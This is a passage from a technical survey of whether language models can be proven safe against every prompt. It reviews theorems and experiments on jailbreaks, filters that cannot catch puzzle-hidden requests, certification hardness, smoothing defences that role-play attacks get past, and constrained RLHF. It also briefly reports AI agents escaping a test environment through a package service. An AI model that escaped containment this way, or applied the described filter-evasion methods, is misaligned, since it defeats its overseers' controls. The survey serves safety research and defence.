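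Later research has tested the Bayesian picture through in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayes' rule to derive a curve for how likely a behaviour becomes as examples accumulate. The curve has separate terms for the starting weight on the behaviour and for how well the model has learned it.

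They fitted this curve to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning lowered the starting weight on harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the weight still climbed until it levelled off near its maximum. One would expect both results if training makes α smaller without removing P₋.

Other curves fit just as well as the Bayesian one. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian curve's average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve that doesn't assume Bayesian learning. On small models trained from scratch, the Bayesian curve did best at predicting the rest of the data from the first 5%, which is some evidence for the Bayesian account. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

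Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found evidence that it is not. They tested the martingale property, which roughly means that a learner's current prediction should equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. A Bayesian learner must have this property when the order of the examples doesn't matter. The language models violated it, and their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

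That rules out the simplest kind of mixture, in which each part produces examples independently. It doesn't refute the theorem's assumption, because P₋ and P₊ may have memory and be sensitive to order. The theorem is best read as an idealised account of why context can undo safety training.

### Can training remove the bad part?

If training could reduce α to zero, the theorem would no longer apply. *Mission Impossible* explains why standard RLHF won't get there. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy means that the best policy is proportional to

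π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/k),

where π_ref is the reference policy, r is the reward and k is the strength of the penalty. A harmful response can have a very low reward, but the exponential is never zero, so any response that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. With k = 0.5, a response that scores 10 points below another becomes about 500 million times less likely relative to it, and no more than that.

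This argument shows that individual harmful responses remain possible, but not that a component does. The paper's theorem that jailbreaks are unavoidable also assumes that the attacker can find prompts that move the model's response distribution a set distance towards harm. That is much of what one would want the theorem to prove.

*Mission Impossible* also proposes a remedy, which is to compare the model's responses to harmful prompts with the reference policy's responses to safer versions of those prompts. The penalty then no longer pulls the model back towards harmful responses. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this lowered the average success rate across eleven kinds of test from 42.0% to 37.0%, which is an improvement but still far from zero.

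It may be possible to erase a behaviour with heavier training, though the model would probably become less useful. Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on text from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them to favour one. A little fine-tuning mostly changed how much weight the models initially gave each source, while more of it also damaged their knowledge of the other four. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the unwanted sources stopped reappearing. Training on contrasting pairs of good and bad text changed the models' knowledge more, but it also made them worse at the source they were supposed to favour. Ordinary instruction tuning seems to stop well short of erasing a behaviour.

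### Context windows and other safeguards

The theorem guarantees a violating prompt only if the required length fits in the model's context window. This limit is unlikely to protect the model much. A window of 4,096 tokens holds about 200 sentences of 20 tokens each. At β = 5, these supply 1,000 units of evidence, so a prompt of the required length fits unless α is below about 10^(−430). Even then, a shorter violating prompt may exist, because the formula gives an upper limit on the length needed.

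Many developers place fixed instructions about good behaviour before the user's text. Wolf and colleagues prove, under some extra assumptions, that this lengthens the required prompt in proportion to the instructions' length. With their estimates for agreeableness, ten sentences of instructions raise the bound from under 2 sentences to about 21. On the Llama model itself, however, the default instructions delayed the change in behaviour by only about one sentence. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies have a similar protective effect because they are evidence for P₊.

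Another safeguard is to draw n responses and return the best-behaved one. (This is called best-of-n sampling, not to be confused with the Best-of-N attack, which does the reverse.) A bad response is returned only if all n are bad, yet this adds just (log n)/β sentences to the bound. For n = 1,000, that is between 0.3 and 1.4 sentences. The result assumes that all n candidates come from the model. If one of them were always a fixed refusal, a perfect scorer would never return anything harmful, and the guarantee would depend on the scorer.

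The theorem also assumes that nobody intervenes on the model's weights or activations while it runs. Wolf and colleagues suggest that methods that steer the activations directly may avoid the theorem's conclusion, but they don't guarantee it.

### Inputs that aren't text

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved a result that sounds even stronger, without assuming a mixture. They showed that for any output, some input makes a transformer of the usual design produce it. This is because each layer normalises its input x, computes a correction from the normalised version, and adds the correction to x. Normalising keeps the correction bounded, whereas x can be arbitrarily large. If x is a single number, the sum must pass through every value as x runs from minus infinity to infinity. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many dimensions.

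However, the theorem's inputs are embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and the theorem allows any numbers. Text prompts can produce only a finite set of these inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks that use text prompts. A transformer that refused every text prompt would still have the property they prove.

In a demonstration on GPT-2, an input was found that decodes to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published long after the model was trained. The result matters if an attacker can set the embeddings directly, as anyone running an open model can, but it can't establish that X contains a violating prompt.

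### Prompts that a fast filter can't recognise

A developer who suspects that violating prompts exist might try to filter them out before they reach the model. The constraint then applies to the filter and model together, and a blocked prompt does no harm. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no fast filter can block the violating prompts.

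Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve. In the classic version, the solver squares a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. For example, starting with 2 and squaring ten times with n = 77 gives 2^1,024 mod 77. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and get 2⁴ = 16 at once. Anyone else has to do the ten squarings one after another. When n is large enough, nobody knows a shortcut that avoids finding the primes, and extra computers don't help because each step uses the result of the one before.

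The theorem shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a second source whose prompts each hide a harmful request behind a puzzle. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and act on the request. A filter that runs much faster can't solve it, and without the solution the filter can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If it lets through 99% of the innocent prompts, it must also let through about 99% of the harmful ones, so the filtered system still has violating prompts.

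The result depends on the cryptographic assumption that these puzzles take that long to solve. It also depends on the filter having less computing time than the model, because a filter with as much time could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter defeats its purpose, since a developer who could build and trust one might as well use it in place of the model. The variety of prompts matters because a filter could otherwise keep a list of approved prompts and reject the rest.

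Above all, the theorem relies on a specially constructed model, designed to look for puzzles and follow the instructions it finds inside them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model "may exhibit contrived behavior", and they haven't shown that any deployed model behaves this way. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later turned into real ones, such as the flaw behind a theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to prove that a fast filter works for every possible model, but a developer with a specific model only needs a filter that works for that model.

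The theorem also does not prevent a second filter from checking the response. If the constructed model answers the hidden request in plain language, a filter that recognises harmful text can block the answer. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. For this theorem they construct the standard of harm as well as the model, so that a response counts as harmful because it contains a message that no efficient filter can read. They accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

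## Can the constraint be proved without sampling prompts?

If a model has no violating prompt, someone might be able to prove it by analyzing how the model works instead of testing it. Such proofs exist for very simple models and for systems that can only return certain outputs. For open-ended models, each existing certificate covers only a single prompt, prompts close to a given one, or attacks that fit some assumption.

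### One example or a proof

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compares the claims "this program has an exploit" and "this program has no exploit". The first is a Σ₁ statement, a claim that some object passes a check that a computer can finish. One working exploit proves it. The second is a Π₁ statement, a claim about every object of some kind. A list of failed attacks proves it only if it includes every possible attack, so in practice the claim needs a proof that covers all the cases together.

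"Some prompt causes harm" and "no prompt causes harm" differ in the same way, but an example of the first takes more work to check when the threshold τ is above zero, because a single harmful response to x proves only that g(x) > 0. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) proves that deciding exactly whether a given prompt exceeds a fixed threshold is, in general, as hard as counting the random choices that lead to harm. If g(x) is well above τ, repeated sampling can still show with high confidence that x exceeds the threshold.

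### What undecidability rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Kang and Kim apply this result to safety. If a program that breaks some rule is made to run an arbitrary harmless computation first, it will break the rule only if that computation stops. A procedure that sorted all programs into safe and unsafe could therefore determine whether any computation stops, so no such procedure can exist.

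Kang and Kim prove that any computable method of proposing attacks, even an AI trained on every known exploit, will miss infinitely many unsafe programs if a computable rule decides when it gives up.

But this limit applies to a single procedure for all programs, so it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out a violation. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step will never reach 7, because it is always even. This proof covers infinitely many steps without running any of them. The search for an invariant may fail, and some safe programs have no proof in a given formal system, but it may still be possible to prove that a given language model is safe.

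Similar limits hold for idealised versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers that write out intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation, so Turing's limit applies to them too. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies simpler transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it, and proves that no procedure can determine, for every such transformer, whether some text makes it accept. The proof builds transformers that accept a text only if it describes a legal arrangement of tiles, and no procedure can always tell whether such an arrangement exists. It uses "hardmax" attention, which attends only to the highest-scoring positions, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds for the softmax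 attention of ordinary models.

### What a finite context window changes

These results depend on inputs or computations of unlimited length. A model with a finite context window and a cap on response length can receive only finitely many prompts, and a computer could in principle work out g(x) for each, so undecidability doesn't strictly apply. Kang and Kim point out that the same is true of any real machine, since n bits of memory have at most 2ⁿ states, but that nobody can check all those states in practice.

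Feng and Stiller study how hard it is to decide whether the probability of a forbidden output is at most τ for every prompt up to length L, which is almost exactly the worst-case constraint. They first consider a model that always gives the same response to the same prompt. Deciding whether a violating prompt exists is then NP-complete, which means that a proposed violating prompt is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

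The proof uses a model that reads the prompt as a list of true and false values. It outputs a forbidden string if those values satisfy a certain logical formula, and a safe string otherwise. Jailbreaking this model means finding values that satisfy the formula, and certifying it means proving that no such values exist. Most researchers believe that the problem classes NP and co-NP are different. If they are, some safe models have no short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly. When the model samples randomly and the threshold is between zero and one, exact certification is at least as hard and probably harder, because the certifier must also count random choices at each prompt.

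Sälzer and colleagues likewise find that capping the input length makes their problem decidable but NP-complete. Arithmetic with a fixed number of bits, which real hardware uses, makes it decidable even without a cap, but the problem can then be even harder.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, give a stronger result for transformers in which each position attends to just one other. Deciding whether any input makes such a transformer accept provably takes memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size. The shortest accepted input can be doubly exponentially long, roughly 2 to the power 2ᴺ tokens for a description of size N. At N = 10, that is a 309-digit number. A context window helps by excluding failures that occur only on prompts this long.

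These hardness results concern the worst case over a class of models, including ones built to encode puzzles. An ordinary trained model could be easier to certify, but a developer can't count on a tool that quickly returns a correct verdict for every model.

### A proof that covers 10^5,000 prompts

For a simple enough model, it is possible to check every prompt without running them one by one. Feng and Stiller show this for a model with a single attention head, which averages information from the whole prompt. Suppose that the token at position i gets a weight bᵢ > 0 and contributes a value vᵢ, and that the model gives a harmful answer when

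(Σ bᵢvᵢ) / (Σ bᵢ) + β > 0,

where β is a fixed number. The sum of the weights is positive, so multiplying by it gives an equivalent condition:

Σ bᵢ(vᵢ + β) > 0.

Each position now contributes separately to the total, so we can find the worst prompt by choosing the token with the largest contribution at each position. With 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes 10^8 small calculations and covers all 10^5,000 prompts. If that prompt's total is zero or less, no prompt of that length gets a harmful answer.

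The method still works if earlier layers attend only to short stretches of neighbouring tokens. It fails with two heads, because they give two fractions with different denominators and the contributions no longer separate. Exact certification then becomes as hard as in the general case. An efficient method exists for any fixed number of heads if it only has to distinguish clear passes from clear failures. But with two successive layers that each attend to the whole prompt, the problem is hard again, even with one head per layer and a reasonable margin. Large language models have dozens of layers with many heads in each.

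### Verifiers for one prompt

Another approach keeps the full-sized model and asks about a single prompt. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, search the tree of possible responses to that prompt. Their verifier repeatedly picks the most probable unresolved branch. If the response there is complete, a fixed test labels it safe or harmful; otherwise the verifier extends it by a token. At every stage,

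harmful probability found ≤ g(x) ≤ harmful probability found + unresolved probability.

Suppose the search has found safe responses with total probability 0.90 and harmful ones with 0.02, which leaves 0.08 unresolved. Then g(x) is between 0.02 and 0.10, so whether the prompt meets a threshold of 0.05 is still undecided. If another 0.06 turns out to be safe, the upper bound falls to 0.04 and the verifier has proved that this prompt complies.

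The upper bound makes such a proof possible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* computes only a lower bound. One of its experiments prompted Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful response and could only bound g(x) between 0 and 0.264. The tree search proved that g(x) was at least 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴. This rules out τ = 0 but leaves open whether the prompt meets a limit of 0.05.

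Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text. With the same budget, their verifier proved that up to 7.6 times as many prompts were risky as a sampling-based method did. Proving compliance can take much longer when safe responses vary a lot. If a response has 20 places where two wordings are equally likely, there are about a million possible responses, and a verifier has to examine nearly all of them to account for 95% of the probability.

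The certificate covers one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues also run the verifier on randomly drawn prompts, which gives a statistical bound over the distribution of prompts, not a worst-case bound.

### Voting over altered copies

Smoothing defences try to cover more prompts at once. They make many randomly altered copies of a prompt, run the model on each and follow the majority. SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and others introduced in 2023, changes individual characters. Its certificate applies to attacks that add a suffix, often gibberish, to a plain harmful request, and it assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed.

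Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models, using attacks built from 500 malicious prompts. The attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but their success rate didn't drop to zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the rate after k changes was about

0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

so roughly 1.3% of attacks would succeed however many characters changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore allow altered copies to succeed with probability up to ε once k characters have changed.

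In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, ε is 0.05, which the formula reaches at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the defence alters 24 of the 240 at random. At least six of the altered characters fall in the suffix about 98% of the time, so each copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies for a 95% guarantee, which is more than their formula requires.

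However, the 5% is an average over many attacks, while the formula requires it to hold for each suffix separately. Suppose 95% of suffixes always failed when altered and 5% always worked. The average would still be 5%, but voting wouldn't stop the suffixes that always worked, and an attacker could look for those. The certificate therefore covers only requests with a sufficiently fragile suffix, and a developer can't verify that condition for attacks nobody has seen. The certificate also assumes the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes.

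### Prompts within a few changes of a given one

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, aim for a certificate that doesn't depend on the attack being fragile. Their defence makes copies of the prompt, hides a random share of the user's tokens in each while keeping the developer's template intact, and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. They also fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from the remaining tokens. The certificate is meant to cover every prompt that differs from the original in at most r of the user's tokens.

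With 70% of tokens visible, the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that optimises a suffix, fell from 84.2% to 1.2% on Llama 3 8B. Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against this attack, and a median of 8 in a separate comparison.

The reported radii don't follow from the proof. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides all r changed tokens. The theorem requires the margin of the vote to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the proof covers only margins above 2(1 − ρ). At 70% visibility, a single changed token is hidden with probability 0.3, so the margin would have to exceed 1.4, but a margin can't be larger than 1. No guarantee is possible here without knowing more about the model, because the changed token appears in 70% of the copies, and if it fools the model in all of them, the attacker wins the vote.

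The proof can work only when ρ is above one half. If a share s of the tokens is visible, ρ is at most (1 − s)^r, which gives the third column below. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens visible | Median radius reported | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
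| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

The error doesn't affect the fall in attack success, because that was measured in tests. But the proof supports a radius above one token only at settings where the model loses much of its ability.

Even a correct certificate of this kind would leave out most prompts. Suppose a system refuses the request "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's front door?" and someone has proved that it will still refuse after any three changes. If each word is one token, the proof covers about 10^17 other strings, including the same question about the back door. "What would open next door's entrance while the family is away?" also has 11 words, but it isn't covered because it differs in every position. There are 10^55 prompts of that length, so the certificate covers about one in 10^38 of them, and none that are longer or shorter.

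A developer could certify more starting prompts, but would need one near every possible prompt. That would require an impossibly large covering set, as testing would.

### When the attacker changes the meaning

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested attacks that don't have the form the certificates assume. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 billion to 35 billion parameters. The prompts used fluent language, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, so they had no odd suffix to damage or remove.

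The attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time on average without a defence and 15.17% with SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM changes a few characters in the prompt, but in a story about plane-crash survivors who need weapons, that doesn't change the request. On Phi-4, the success rate rose from 24% to 38%, possibly because the changes made the model worse at recognising requests it should refuse. That was the largest rise among 30 combinations of model and defence, and Pratap and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some of it may be due to chance.

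Erase-and-Check provides a certificate that covers a harmful request followed by any suffix of up to d tokens. The defence deletes tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. One of these versions is the original request, so the filter catches the attack if it would have caught the request alone. With d = 20 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the certificate covers 10^100 suffixes for each request, far more than a small radius covers.

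Against the role-play prompts, though, the attack success rate was 13.16% whether the defence could delete 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The harmful request was part of the whole scenario, and no shortened version exposed it. When another defence paraphrased each prompt before voting, the attack success rate was 16.00%, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the harmful meaning.

The averages mostly reflect two models, because the other four refused all of these prompts without any defence. An automated judge also did most of the labelling. But the results are consistent with the theorems, since the prompts fall outside the sets the certificates cover. The attackers hadn't even tailored their prompts to the defences.

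### Safety by restricting what the system can do

It would still be wrong to conclude that no useful system can have a certificate for every prompt. Suppose that a system can only return responses from a fixed list, and that people have checked that each one is harmless. The model chooses which response to return. Then

g(x) = Σ π(y|x) · 0 = 0 for every prompt x, summing over the responses y on the list.

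If a model can only pick from a fixed list of harmless responses, a jailbreak can change which response it picks but cannot make it produce a harmful one. A system that always refuses is the special case where the list has one response.

The argument works only if each response is harmless after any prompt. "Yes" looks innocent, but not as an answer to "Is it safe to mix these two cleaning products?" Feng and Stiller avoid this problem by using a judge that reads only the output. A vetted list, however, must contain only responses that are harmless whatever the prompt. Even then, it doesn't prevent harm spread over several prompts. With 1,024 responses to choose from, each choice can carry ten bits, so a fooled model could spell out a forbidden text in code.

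A bank could answer common questions this way, but the system couldn't write a new letter or debug a customer's program, because nobody would have checked the text in advance. Letting the model combine vetted sentences wouldn't solve the problem, because a thousand sentences give 10^30 possible ten-sentence replies, too many to check, and harmless sentences can add up to harmful instructions. Wadhwa and colleagues warn that building safety into a model's design or training can significantly reduce its capabilities.

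Developers can restrict the input instead. Feng and Stiller describe a wrapper that runs the model only on an approved set of prompts and gives a fixed safe reply to everything else. If the model is safe on the approved set, the whole system is safe for every prompt, and developers can check every prompt in the set if it is small enough. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in models and ran every prompt in sets of 4,096. A random check of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in about 41% of the 30 combinations of model and secret that leaked.

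Even a complete check applies only to the system as it was run. When Feng and Stiller processed prompts in batches instead of one at a time, the verdict changed for one of 48 combinations. Kang and Kim make the more general point that a proof is about a mathematical model of a system, and the deployed system may do things the model leaves out. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment through a service for fetching software packages. The tests had treated the service only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also use it to send requests to other servers. A valid safety proof that made the same assumption would not have prevented the escape.

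## What does constrained fine-tuning guarantee?

Several fine-tuning methods have safety theorems, but most of these limit only the average harm over prompts from D. Two theorems cover every prompt. They apply to methods that train the model against an attacker, and they assume that training reaches an exact equilibrium. Checking that assumption is as hard as checking the worst-case constraint.

### Duality for an average limit

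Safe RLHF trains the model on reward minus λ times cost, and adjusts λ along the way. For this to find the best policy within the limit, some value of λ has to lead there. Let R(π) be the average reward and C(π) the average cost. For each λ, let d(λ) be the highest value that any policy achieves on

R(π) − λ(C(π) − τ).

A policy within the limit receives no penalty, so d(λ) is at least the best reward available within the limit. The problem has strong duality if the smallest d(λ) equals that best reward, in which case searching over λ finds its exact value.

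*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) states the textbook theorem that strong duality holds if the problem is convex and satisfies Slater's condition, which means that some policy stays strictly below the limit. As *Double Duality* (2024) explains, Slater's condition also puts an upper bound on the best λ. The condition is easy to meet when the limit is on average harm, since a model that refuses harmful requests usually stays strictly below it.

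Convexity is harder. The problem is convex if π can assign any probabilities to responses, but not in terms of a network's weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, work out how much this matters. They assume that for every policy there are network weights that reproduce it to within a small error a at every prompt. The smallest d(λ) for the network then exceeds the best reward the network can achieve within the limit by at most

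a(M + k + Mλ′),

where M is the largest possible score, k is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy, and λ′ is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. For example, with M = 20, k = 0.1, λ′ = 1 and a = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.4 points.

A second theorem bounds the difference in average cost between the trained policy and the ideal policy. The bound grows with √a, so a network that approximates policies 100 times as well has a bound 10 times as tight. The theorem requires the approximation to be good at every prompt, but its conclusion covers only the average over D.

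Their method trains the model fully at one value of λ, measures the average cost, changes λ and trains again. An earlier method calculates λ once and trains once. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on Alpaca-7B, using seven targets for the improvement in average safety score, ranging from 3 to 9 points. The repeated method stayed closer to the targets. The one-step method tended to fall short of the low targets and overshoot the high ones.

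They also trained a Llama 2 model under 14 combinations of targets for harmlessness and humour, and it generally met both targets. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 points when each target was an improvement of 0.2, but fell by 0.02 when each was 1.0. All the targets were averages, so the results are useful to a developer who wants to control an average.

### Learning the limit from comparisons

Du and colleagues save memory by training directly on pairs of responses that people have compared, without building separate reward and cost models. Their theorem goes further in one respect, because it covers the true cost underlying people's judgements rather than a learned estimate of it. With high probability, the average constraint violation shrinks towards zero as the number of training rounds and human labels grows, provided the comparisons cover the relevant prompts and responses well enough.

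The bound treats every pair of a prompt and a response as a separate case, so a comparison gives no information about similar pairs. The bound also multiplies the uncertainty about each pair by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of possible pairs. Even for one prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens, and the square root of that is 10^250. No dataset could be large enough to offset such a factor. A second version of the method collects new comparisons during training, which removes the dependence on the original data, but its bound also grows with the number of pairs.

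Real networks generalise between similar prompts, so the method probably works far better than the bound suggests. In tests on Alpaca-7B, it scored higher than every rival on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, its best version came second to the final Safe RLHF model. But most of those runs fixed λ between 1 and 4, whereas the theorem covers an algorithm that updates λ.

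### A statistical test before release

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more direct approach called HC-RLHF. It uses the Seldonian framework, in which a learning algorithm returns a solution only if the solution passes a safety test, and otherwise reports that it found none.

The method splits the prompts into two sets. It trains a candidate model on one set, under a deliberately pessimistic limit that adds a margin to the measured average cost. It then runs the candidate on the m prompts in the other set and calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

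sample average + t · s/√m.

s is the standard deviation of the measured costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For 90% confidence and a large m, t is about 1.28. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. The developer chooses δ, and the theorem guarantees that the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ.

The test uses fresh prompts, so its validity doesn't depend on how the model was trained or whether duality holds. The theorem assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts. If costs have known upper and lower limits, a different bound works without that assumption.

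In the main experiment, Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times with δ = 0.1 and a small Qwen model, and it never returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 9.5% (by the calculation behind the rule of three), so 30 runs are just enough to support the promised 10%. In a second experiment, they tried five limits from 0 down to −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

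"Unsafe" here means only that the average cost is too high. Take the Llama 2 model from the discussion of safety compensation, whose average cost was −0.58 with a spread of 16.70. On 4,000 test prompts, a model with those figures would have an upper bound of

−0.58 + 1.28 × 16.70/√4,000 ≈ −0.24,

so it would pass at a limit of zero, even though nearly half its responses might be unsafe.

Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used, so their data doesn't determine where zero should be. Comparisons depend only on the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well. An average cost below zero is therefore little evidence of safety unless someone has separately checked where safe responses end and unsafe ones begin.

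Finally, the guarantee requires deployment prompts to come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection, and that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common.

### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues replace the adjustable λ with a large fixed one, in a method called CS-RLHF. Their objective is

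R(π) − λ · max(C(π) − τ, 0),

so the model pays nothing while its average cost is within the limit. Penalties of this kind can enforce a limit exactly, or nearly so, without any search for the right λ. Their theorem states that if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and λ is at least R_max/η, then the best policy for this objective has an average cost of at most τ + η.

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose R_max = 1, τ = 0, every safe response has reward −1 and cost 0, and every unsafe response has reward 1 and cost 1. With η = 0.6, the theorem's λ is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A policy that always responds unsafely then scores 1 − 1.67 = −0.67, which is higher than the −1 scored by a policy that always responds safely. The best policy therefore exceeds the limit τ by 1, which is more than η.

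The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a reward of at least zero, which may not be true. Doubling λ to 2R_max/η fixes the proof, because any policy that exceeds the limit by more than η then scores below −R_max, while every policy within the limit scores at least −R_max. If rewards run from −10 to 10 and η is 0.1, the corrected λ is 200. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by experiment, because λ = 30 already brought every response they plotted within the limit but made many of them much less helpful.

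RePO clips each response's cost before averaging, while CS-RLHF averages the costs first and then clips. Low-cost responses can therefore still offset high-cost ones in CS-RLHF, although only to a limited extent because costs run from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.5, if half of a model's responses have a cost of 0.05 and the other half have a cost of 0.90, the average is 0.475 and the model incurs no penalty.

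CS-RLHF performed much better than Safe RLHF in experiments. On 120 jailbreak prompts that weren't in the training data, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. These responses were graded by the same new cost model used to train the CS-RLHF policy, so the results may be biased in its favor. In a separate check on 1,000 prompts, the cost model classified 898 of the CS-RLHF policy's responses as safe, but human experts judged 56 of those to be unsafe. In direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts, human judges found CS-RLHF's response less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. Pandit and colleagues warn that their models may not stay safe as jailbreaks evolve.

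One of their results does apply to single prompts. After training, the system draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times its excess cost. If at least one of the N is within the limit, and λ is large enough (with the same correction), the returned response exceeds the limit by at most η. This holds for any prompt, including one an attacker wrote. As with best-of-n sampling in general, including a fixed refusal among the candidates would ensure that one is always safe, but the guarantee would still depend on the cost model.

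### Why a strict limit breaks duality

RePO caps the cost of every response at zero. Peng and colleagues remark that strong duality is "very likely to fail" under such strict constraints, because the constraints may not satisfy Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly below the limit. Clipped costs are never negative, so no policy can stay below a limit of zero.

Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses that are equally helpful and equally likely under the reference policy, and that the unsafe one has cost 5. For a given λ, the best policy makes each response's probability proportional to e^(−λc/k), where c is its clipped cost. With k = 1, the unsafe response has probability

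e^(−5λ) / (1 + e^(−5λ)).

The probability of the unsafe response is 0.67% at λ = 1 and 0.0045% at λ = 2. It approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it at any finite λ. In this example d(λ) still approaches the right answer, but there is no finite λ at which it gets there, so a training algorithm has no value to converge to. If the limit allowed the unsafe response 5% of the time, λ = 0.59 would be enough.

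Peng and colleagues avoid the difficulty by never swapping the order of moves. In their version of the problem, the developer picks a policy, and λ then rises without limit if any response is unsafe. This is almost by definition equivalent to the strict constraint. However, the algorithm they run caps λ, so the equivalence is no longer exact.

A worst-case constraint with τ above zero doesn't have this problem, since refusing everything satisfies the constraint with room to spare at every prompt. But it needs a separate Lagrange multiplier for each prompt, and an algorithm can adjust the multipliers only for prompts it encounters.

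| Method | What the theorem shows | Prompts covered | Which cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dual training (Zhang and colleagues) | Average cost is close to that of the ideal policy | Average over D | Learned | Room to spare; the network can approximate any policy; each round of training finds the optimum |
| Primal-dual preference training (Du and colleagues) | Average violation shrinks with more data and training | Average over D | The true cost behind people's judgements | Room to spare; comparisons with enough coverage |
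| HC-RLHF (Chittepu and colleagues) | Average cost is within the limit with chosen confidence, or no model is returned | Average over D | Learned | Normal sample average; deployment prompts also come from D |
| CS-RLHF (Pandit and colleagues) | Average cost is at most η over the limit | Average over D | Learned | Training finds the optimum; λ is at least 2R_max/η |
| RePO (Peng and colleagues) | The clipped problem is equivalent to capping every response's cost | Every prompt in D | Learned | λ can rise without limit |

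### Putting an attacker in the training loop

None of the five theorems covers prompts that D never produces. An obvious remedy is to let an opponent choose the prompts during training, as an opponent chose the distribution ν in the Lagrangian for the worst-case constraint. Liu and colleagues do this in Self-RedTeam, where the same language model rewrites a request as the attacker and responds to it as the defender, and a separate model scores the result.

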